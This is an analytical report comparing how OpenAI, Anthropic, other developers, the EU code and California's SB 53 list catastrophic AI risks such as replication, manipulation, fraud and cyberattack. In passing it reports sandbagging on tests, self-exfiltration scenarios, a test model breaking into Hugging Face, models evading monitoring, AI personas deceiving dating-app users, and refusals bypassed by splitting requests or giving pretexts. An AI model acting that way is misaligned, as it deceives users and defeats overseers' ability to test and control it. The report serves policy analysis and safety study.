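In 2023 autonomous replication was a headline danger for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Within two years both had reduced its status.

Anthropic acted first, in version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024. It replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to complete, unaided, a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test further and prepare stronger safeguards, but the policy would no longer automatically require them. Anthropic saw this level of autonomy as a step towards more dangerous systems, which might automate AI research or earn money to run copies of themselves. The automatic requirement now applied to models that could automate AI research.

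OpenAI followed in April 2025 by splitting its "model autonomy" category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category because it posed a distinct, plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk that AI abilities would accelerate rapidly and be hard to follow. Replication and long-range autonomy became Research Categories because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", though OpenAI thought both could become Tracked Categories later.

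OpenAI's stated problem with replication was the threat model. It did not claim that replication had become less likely or that models had proved bad at it. Copying is not a catastrophe in itself, so a threat model has to explain how the copies would kill thousands of people. OpenAI's definition makes this harder, because it counts only severe harm that a replicating model causes *without* using abilities from the Tracked Categories. A model that spread by breaking into computers would fall under the cybersecurity category, and one that spread and then designed a virus would fall under the biological category. That leaves a model that copies itself, resists shutdown and commits enough ordinary crime to cause a disaster. It is reasonable to find that scenario underdeveloped, but it is narrow partly because OpenAI assigned the more dangerous versions to other categories.

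This is a sensible way to avoid counting one danger twice, provided that the other categories cover it. A model could be able to rent servers with stolen money and hide there, yet fall short of the "high" threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI says it would respond to discovering such an ability by making replication a Tracked Category, so it would still have to write thresholds and decide on safeguards after the model existed.

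Anthropic still considers this danger, but under another heading. One of the eight pathways for sabotage examined in its February 2026 report is "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control and runs independently.

### Dangers that are hard to test

The criterion "measurable" can exclude even a large danger if the tests for it are poor. The clearest case is sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing. A model that does this well might also evade a test designed to detect sandbagging, so the most serious cases would be the hardest to measure. Yet sandbagging affects every Tracked Category, since a false result could place a dangerous model below its threshold.

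OpenAI's answer is to put such dangers in the Research Category while it develops better tests. If it finds sandbagging, it plans either to use a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the framework more broadly in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), saying that its purpose was to focus on catastrophic risks and that it was not the "be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

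OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports her. After the Hugging Face incident, it began requiring monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated its more capable models with tools, without waiting for each model to cross a threshold in a Tracked Category. It also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This shows that a safeguard doesn't have to depend on a precise test of the danger. It also suggests that the framework's categories had left a gap.

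Anthropic, by contrast, sees more reason to concentrate on prevention when early signs of a threat are hard to detect, so poor measurement can move a risk up its list. The report includes novel chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic calls that threat model "inherently uncertain". Ease of measurement still affects what Anthropic tests. The automated research category on its list covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

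OpenAI could also report on dangers that it cannot yet test well. With each major model, it could publish what it tried to measure in every Research Category and how confident it was in the results, even if its confidence was low.

### What counts as plausible

None of these tests sets a minimum probability for a risk to count as plausible. OpenAI requires only an identifiable pathway, and people can write a detailed pathway to a very unlikely event. Detail can mislead, because it makes a story easier to picture while adding steps that might fail. A plot with six independent steps, each with an even chance of success, succeeds less than 2 per cent of the time. That might still justify expensive safeguards if millions of lives were at stake, but a developer can't judge this without estimating the probability.

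Anthropic does take likelihood into account, and its check against history gives sceptics something definite to dispute. But most of the disagreement is about the exception for cases in which AI might change the historical pattern, and the company expresses its overall ratings in phrases such as "very low but not negligible".

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the first draft of the EU code, argued that some of the proposed risks lacked scientific consensus or a basis in evidence, and that work on them would draw resources away from risks with better recent evidence. It also argued that small developers would suffer most, because they rely on shared, open solutions, which are hard to build when researchers don't agree on the problem. This is a strong argument for asking what evidence supports each category. But requiring consensus before listing a risk would be too strict,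 because researchers might not agree about a new kind of weapon until someone had used it.

The developers have no common standard and instead offer review by people with relevant knowledge. OpenAI consults outside researchers, industry bodies and the American government, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. Anthropic aims to have outside experts publish their own views of its reasoning, including any disagreements. Its policy requires this review only when the trust requests it, or when a report covers models able to automate AI research and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

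## Which categories developers and laws list today

Every major list includes help with biological and chemical weapons, and almost every list includes cyberattack. The lists differ most on harmful manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice includes it among the risks developers should assess, California's SB 53 leaves it out, and OpenAI covers it only in the document it writes for regulators.

### The lists side by side

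OpenAI's list is due to change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the text, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One reason was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Any framework that ties safeguards to estimated ability has this weakness, since a model whose ability is underestimated gets too few safeguards. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed.

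OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The company thinks such documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised safeguards by stage in a model's life: containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. These safeguards apply to any kind of harm, so they could catch a danger that OpenAI had miscategorised or missed.

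Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but the page still lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. SB 53 has its own list, based on what a model does in a single incident.

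In the table, "triggers safeguards" means a document sets a level of ability at which the developer plans stronger protection. "Under study" means the document names the risk but has no settled threshold. "Required" means the law or code tells developers to address the risk.

| Risk category | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 |
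|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Triggers safeguards | Triggers safeguards | Triggers safeguards | Required | Required |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | Under study | Absent | Required | Required |
| Cyberattack | Triggers safeguards | Triggers safeguards | Absent | Required | Required if the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Under study | Absent | Required | Absent |
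| Loss of control | Under study | Under study | Triggers reporting | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Triggers safeguards | Triggers safeguards, as part of loss of control | Triggers safeguards | Required, as part of loss of control | Absent |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Absent | Under study, as part of loss of control | Absent | Absent | Required |

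Other developers' frameworks from 2025 covered mostly the same main risks. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Amazon's covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Microsoft's was similar but included automated AI research in a wider category called advanced autonomy. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, grouped its risks under malicious use and loss of control.

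Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory had longer lists. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind set levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research, and took an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote a framework with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, tested models for seven kinds of risk in July 2025. Four resembled those on the American lists: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and uncontrolled AI research. The other three were deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

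METR compared the twelve company frameworks published by the end of 2025 and also found that biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research were the most common categories. This agreement is weaker evidence than twelve separate investigations would be, because the companies learn from one another. OpenAI, for example, credits METR's original proposal as an influence and takes advice from the Frontier Model Forum, to which several of its rivals belong. If the people who shaped the early lists overlooked a danger, it could easily be missing from most later lists too.

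### What a threshold commits a developer to

Two documents can require safeguards for the same risk category but impose very different duties. OpenAI's thresholds can delay a model's release or development until safeguards are in place.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. Its own plans vary by category:

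- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic will maintain or improve its current protections, which include filters on the model's answers and rewards for people who find ways around them.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** It will extend those protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share them with policymakers.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** It will publish what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how much risk remains.
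- **Automated research.** It will pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and have at least one outside expert review its findings.

The policy's closest entry to loss of control is misaligned AI, which covers sabotage by a model. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. The policy recommends that the industry make a strong argument that no such sabotage will happen. Anthropic itself promises an account of the risk, and says it expects to meet the industry standard but cannot guarantee it.

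### Why OpenAI has two lists

OpenAI (2026) keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own priorities and uses the newer Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The Frontier Governance Framework is both OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the EU code requires.

The two overlap heavily. They set the same threshold for helping novices with biological or chemical weapons. The highest cyberattack tier in OpenAI's regulatory document describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI described Astra the same way when it rated the model "critical". OpenAI can therefore use much of the same testing for both.

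The documents differ more in how they sort the dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists automated AI research as its own category, called AI self-improvement. The regulatory document, like the EU code, lists it as one cause of loss of control. Within loss of control, OpenAI regards only its tiers for automated AI research as more than exploratory. Its tiers for deception and evading oversight may still change substantially.

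The list in OpenAI's document for regulators is longer than the one in its Preparedness Framework, but it applies to fewer stages of a model's life. OpenAI says the processes in that document cover models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, out of concern that a model might get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework can also restrict a model that is still in development, as it did with Astra in August.

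Different people also control the documents. OpenAI's legal department, working with other staff, decides which updates the regulatory framework needs and oversees them. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States and another, based in Ireland, for compliance in the EU. The Irish company's board and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receive material updates. OpenAI must reassess the framework at least once a year, taking account of changes in the law and in its models.

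This arrangement lets OpenAI meet a legal duty without making every listed risk one of its own priorities. But outsiders must read both documents to learn which dangers OpenAI has named and what it will do about each. The documents also use different scales, with "high" and "critical" thresholds in the Preparedness Framework and tiers numbered one to three in the regulatory document.

### Why Anthropic keeps legal duties separate

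Anthropic says its policy may satisfy some legal requirements but is not meant to be comprehensive. It wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". Anthropic addresses further legal requirements in other documents. One of these, published for California in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

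"Absent" in Anthropic's column therefore means that its voluntary policy omits the risk, not that the company ignores it. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to the policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop CBRN weapons, but the thresholds in version 3.4 mention only chemical and biological weapons.

Keeping the two documents separate also gives a company more freedom. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so breaking an ambitious promise in that framework could lead to a penalty. A voluntary policy is easier to revise, and Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between February and May 2026 and a fifth in July. Anthropic says it separated the documents for focus. The legal motive is an inference from how the law works, but any company in Anthropic's position would have reason to promise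 less in the legal document than it hopes to do.

Some of those revisions needed room for judgement. The July version changed the threshold for automated AI research after discussion of a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it by the same amount. Anthropic decided such a case would not cross the threshold, because overall progress would not be accelerating. A definition like this would be harder to test and correct if each attempt created a new legal duty.

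### Risk judgement and legal demand

OpenAI's two lists are the best available evidence of what the law adds, because the same company wrote both. Only the regulatory list includes harmful manipulation and a set of crimes that a model might commit by itself, which closely follows SB 53. It also makes loss of control a named category with tiers, while the earlier list covered it under a group of research topics. The lists are 13 months apart, so OpenAI's views could have changed. But legal requirements are the more likely explanation, because when OpenAI published the second list, it kept the first as its guide to the most serious risks and did not add manipulation to it.

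Google DeepMind's reason for adding manipulation is less clear. It made the change two months after the EU published its code. Its own research on manipulation may well have been the reason, but the timing doesn't rule out the code.

A legal duty can lead developers to list a risk before they have a way to measure it. The EU code calls for measurable risk tiers, but OpenAI has published none for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, which may be sound but leaves no threshold for assessing a model before release.

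OpenAI and Anthropic both set thresholds for automated AI research, although SB 53 does not name it and the EU code treats it only as a route to loss of control. Its prominence must therefore come mostly from the companies' own judgement, or from judgement they share with the researchers around them. The same is true of biological weapons and cyberattack, which developers were testing for before any law required it.

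The early company lists also heavily influenced the laws. The EU code's four risks match OpenAI's list of October 2023 almost one for one, if manipulation is counted as persuasion and loss of control as replication. The match doesn't prove copying, since the same ideas were circulating among researchers. By the time the code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI had dropped or demoted persuasion, replication and nuclear weapons. Because of the code, all three returned in a document that OpenAI had to publish.

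## Phishing, fraud and persuasion

Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025. The average was roughly $20,000 for each of about a million complaints, which can ruin a household but is far below any threshold for a catastrophe. AI political persuasion raises a similar problem, because a chatbot that shifted each user's opinion only slightly could still affect a close election.

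### Cheaper deception

A phisher without AI has to choose between sending the same clumsy message to a million people and researching one person to write something that person will believe. A language model can gather public information about someone's job and colleagues, write a message that fits, and repeat the process for thousands of other people in whatever languages they speak.

Suppose a tailored email takes an hour of a criminal's time, worth $30, and one recipient in 200 loses $2,000. Each email costs $30 and brings in $10 on average, so the criminal will bother only with rich targets. If a model does the same work for 10 cents, almost anyone is worth targeting. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same economics in cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Automation cut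 the attackers' costs and left their potential gains largely unchanged, so previously marginal targets became worthwhile.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups and counted how many clicked on the link. Generic phishing emails got 12 per cent to click. Emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient got 54 per cent, and so did emails from an AI system that did the research and writing alone. When a person helped the AI, the figure was 56 per cent. With about 25 people in each group, the study was too small to show whether the three kinds of tailored email differed in effect, but the gap between tailored and generic emails was too large to be explained by chance. On this evidence, the models of 2024 wrote phishing emails about as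 well as experts did, for much less money.

For *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam*, Reuters (2025) worked with Heiding to test whether six well-known chatbots would write scam emails aimed at older people. Some refused at first, but often complied when reporters gave a simple pretext, such as doing research. The reporters then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the scams more effective.

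Safeguards still have gaps. In one of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian user was building a phishing portal and other malicious software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. In another case, Russian-speaking spies automated most of their phishing against governments and defence companies. AI workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent emails and watched for victims. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.

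### What people lose

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published separate figures for AI-assisted crime for the first time in its report for 2025. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the centre received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, twice the overall average. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million.

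Phishing itself accounts for little of the money lost to cybercrime. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists it among the most frequent complaints, but it isn't among IC3's ten costliest crimes. Investment fraud leads that list at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect payments, at $3 billion. Phishing losses probably look small because phishing is often the first step in another crime, and the loss is recorded under that crime. Older people lose the most. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, reports that people aged 60 and above lost $7.7 billion, while those in their thirties and forties lost $4.6 billion.

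The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them. But some of the scams behind the $893 million would have worked without AI, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI added. It does give a rough sense of scale, since even if one developer's model had been behind every AI-related loss reported to the FBI that year, the total would have been just under $1 billion.

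In April 2026, Anthropic uncovered a fraud by an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas run by Claude exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in the United States, who paid for their messages with in-app coins. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make the video calls that Claude couldn't. The personas had instructions never to admit that they were automated, and the system tracked which users had begun to suspect this.

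Claude almost never broke character in the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. The fraud was visible only to someone who could look across thousands of accounts. Testing the model before release would probably have missed it, because role-play is a legitimate use.

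### AI against expert persuaders

Fraud depends on deception, but a model that can persuade people with honest arguments also has power over its users. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Volunteers in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

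The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
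|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI seems to be more persuasive because it can deliver more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing when their partner was making things up. A developer that wants its model to persuade honestly therefore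 can't rely on users to reject false claims.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased their donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years.

Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The volunteers had also agreed to take part in a long political discussion for pay, which few people do in ordinary life.

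### Persuasion in ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's views when they haven't asked for an argument. They built a chatbot and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, then divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

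Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The uncertainty range for the 1-point shift includes zero, although a finer scale based on three questions showed a small effect.

Part of the problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to make the argument. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Even among people who did see it, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, against 212 in the open chat, which fits Hackenburg's finding that persuasion depends on the volume of claims.

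The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. The study may also have made covert persuasion look weaker than it could be, because the instructions were deliberately mild and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because few people have fixed views on it, and would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election.

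Covert persuasion could also lose a company customers. Users in the covert group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they hadn't used it noticeably less during the study. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but then more users would notice the persuasion.

Influence operations, which are secret attempts to shape public opinion, also struggle to find an audience. Anthropic described nine that used Claude, and most of the material drew little or no genuine response. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites and promoted them with hundreds of fake accounts, but almost nobody read them. Most of the operations that reached real audiences already had a broadcaster. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude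 to produce pro-Russian material more cheaply for the daily broadcasts of a local radio station, which already had listeners.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion in large part because models could make it cheap. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI observed that strong persuasion is rare and takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce content up to its own level of persuasiveness for almost nothing. It compared a model at the "medium" level to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" that could serve both political campaigns and scammers.

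The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the categories in the April 2025 revision, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. Leaving persuasion out fits the framework's new criteria, since a slow change in public opinion is neither instantaneous nor obviously impossible to correct.

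The decision also meant that OpenAI never had to apply its old scale to the results of 2026. A "medium" model was about as persuasive as a typical person in conversation, and the models that beat champion debaters, some of them OpenAI's own, were clearly better than that. It is hard to say whether they would have counted as "high". A "high" model had to be as effective as someone who can change opinion across a whole country, and such people owe much of their influence to fame or position, which a test of a single conversation doesn't measure. Under the old scale, OpenAI could not have released a model rated "high" without safeguards that lowered its score.

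In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation" in its framework for regulators. OpenAI defines this category as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns as examples. It no longer mentions scams, which the 2023 version named. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the framework's other three categories, but its approach to manipulation is still exploratory.

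### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind went further in September 2025 and set a threshold for manipulation, which it still labels exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it could reliably cause large changes in what people think and do by talking to them in certain high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, so a rival's equally manipulative chatbot doesn't raise the baseline.

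For a model that crosses the threshold, the company recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could help with severe cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It decided against more costly measures because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

The threshold leaves much to judgement, including which contexts count as high-stakes. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests of this ability with human participants. In a study from March 2026, Google DeepMind measured both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. The researchers recorded each person's attitude, then randomly assigned people to a model told to steer them, a model not explicitly told to, or material with no AI. They then measured attitudes and behaviour again.

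A model's willingness to argue for harmful positions matters because developers can change it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports tests of this willingness. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. In later tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, but Gemini 3 Pro tried more often than its predecessor.

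### Whether these harms belong on a catastrophe list

The best reason to leave fraud and persuasion off the list is that a test before release can measure how convincing a model is in a conversation, but not how many such conversations will take place. The field experiment suggests that the number of conversations matters enormously, and Velez and colleagues recommend that future assessments of persuasion measure it. The dating apps are a similar case, because nothing the model did in any one chat would have looked wrong to a tester. Once the fraud and the fake news sites were operating, however, investigators could find them and close the accounts.

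The main argument on the other side is the size of the losses. Americans reported losing about $20 billion to internet crime in 2025. California law treats $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, but only if it comes from a single incident. If AI increased the losses by even a tenth, it would add about $2 billion a year in harm from crimes that already happen. Still, this is a better argument for counting the losses than for delaying a model. Criminals can already use many models that write good scams, so holding back one more would protect few people. Banks, email providers and the police can also act against fraud whichever model the criminals use.

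It is harder to rely on monitoring for elections than for payment fraud, because a country rarely reruns a vote, while a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. An influence campaign that investigators discover a month later may have done permanent damage. Velez and colleagues stress that the measured effects are small and uncertain, but they add that effects of this size could matter in a close election. That is enough to justify keeping manipulation on the list of risks, even without a good threshold.

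Another weakness of monitoring by the developer is that the developer might be doing the manipulating. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The replies were so clumsy that users noticed at once. A subtler instruction could go unnoticed for longer, and the company's misuse team would be badly placed to report it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern, that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

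Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers have become more political. A regulator could run these audits without waiting for the company to define a threshold.

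## Cyberattacks

NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack so far, did about $10 billion in damage in 2017, according to a White House estimate. That is ten times California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but only a twentieth of OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars, if that starts at $200 billion. The attackers didn't need AI, but developers worry that AI could let many more people carry out attacks of that size and make larger ones possible.

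### How a computer crime becomes a catastrophe

The American and British governments blamed the NotPetya cyberattack on Russian military intelligence. The attackers hid the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it copied itself from computer to computer, making the data on each one unreadable. It spread partly through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until somebody stole and published the agency's tools. The attackers were targeting Ukraine, but the program also reached multinational companies with offices there. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to rebuild much of its network and put its losses at up to $300 million.

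Most attacks cost far less, and people have usually been able to restore essential services quickly when an attack stopped them. Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, but staff restored it within hours by operating switches manually. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline closed the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast for several days after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The company paid about $4.4 million.

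AI could make cyberattacks worse by finding more software flaws. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Useful zero-days are rare because even skilled people need a long time to find them. OpenAI counts attacks that use new zero-days among the most serious threats because they are "unpredictable and scarce". A model that found zero-days easily could give a small gang the kind of tool that mainly intelligence agencies used to have.

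AI could also increase the number of attacks by doing work that attackers now do by hand. Suppose a ransomware gang can break into five companies a month, because its members have to explore each network themselves, and each break-in costs the victim $2 million. If a model explored the networks instead and the gang could attack 500 companies a month, the monthly damage would rise from $10 million to $1 billion. Ordinary crime could thus become very costly without any single attack being large. California's law would still treat each break-in as a separate incident, though a program that spreads by itself could do the same damage in one release.

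OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its Astra model, names three catastrophic scenarios:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- an attack that disrupts essential services or the machinery that factories run on
- a break-in at the heart of global finance that costs billions of dollars

An intrusion that cost several billion dollars would fall far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the company is apparently planning for some cyberattacks that don't meet its own definition. A worm would meet the definition if it did about 20 times as much damage as NotPetya, as would a power cut that killed thousands of people by stopping hospitals, heating and clean water. Neither has happened, but smaller attacks of both kinds have.

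### OpenAI's levels and tiers

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, and its 2026 framework for regulators has three tiers. The upper two tiers closely match those thresholds.

| Level | What the model can do | What separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Repeat public information, or give real technical help with known methods of attack | |
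| High, or tier 2 | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model removes a bottleneck that kept attacks few or small |
| Critical, or tier 3 | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Tougher targets, new methods and no need for a human guide |

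A *hardened* system is one its owners have deliberately strengthened against attack. At the "high" level, OpenAI mainly fears that familiar attacks will become too numerous for defenders to handle. At "critical", it fears that one person could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. In its description of tier 2, OpenAI also specifies that the help goes to small organisations, which suggests that the company is less concerned about how much a model would help a large state.

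Another reason for the "high" threshold, according to the framework, is that a model skilled at hacking and able to work alone for long periods might get around the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. That would make every other risk on OpenAI's list harder to track. The company therefore requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, as well as safeguards against misuse before release.

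### From forecast to finding

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, OpenAI said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach the "high" level, which none of its models had yet reached. It pointed to scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) linked the rise to models' ability to work alone for longer, which lets them keep trying different approaches until one succeeds.

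The forecast came true quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "high" for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the "critical" level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and advice from experts. Its policy of acting when it can't rule out a threshold makes sense here, because tests can't prove that nobody will later get more out of a model than the testers did.

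By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold. In the most demanding tests, its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers.

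Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These failures don't rule out a "critical" rating, because that threshold covers "many" hardened systems, not all of them. But the threshold defines neither "many" nor "hardened", so another company could have chosen "high" based on the same evidence. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, although it was more expensive for the company.

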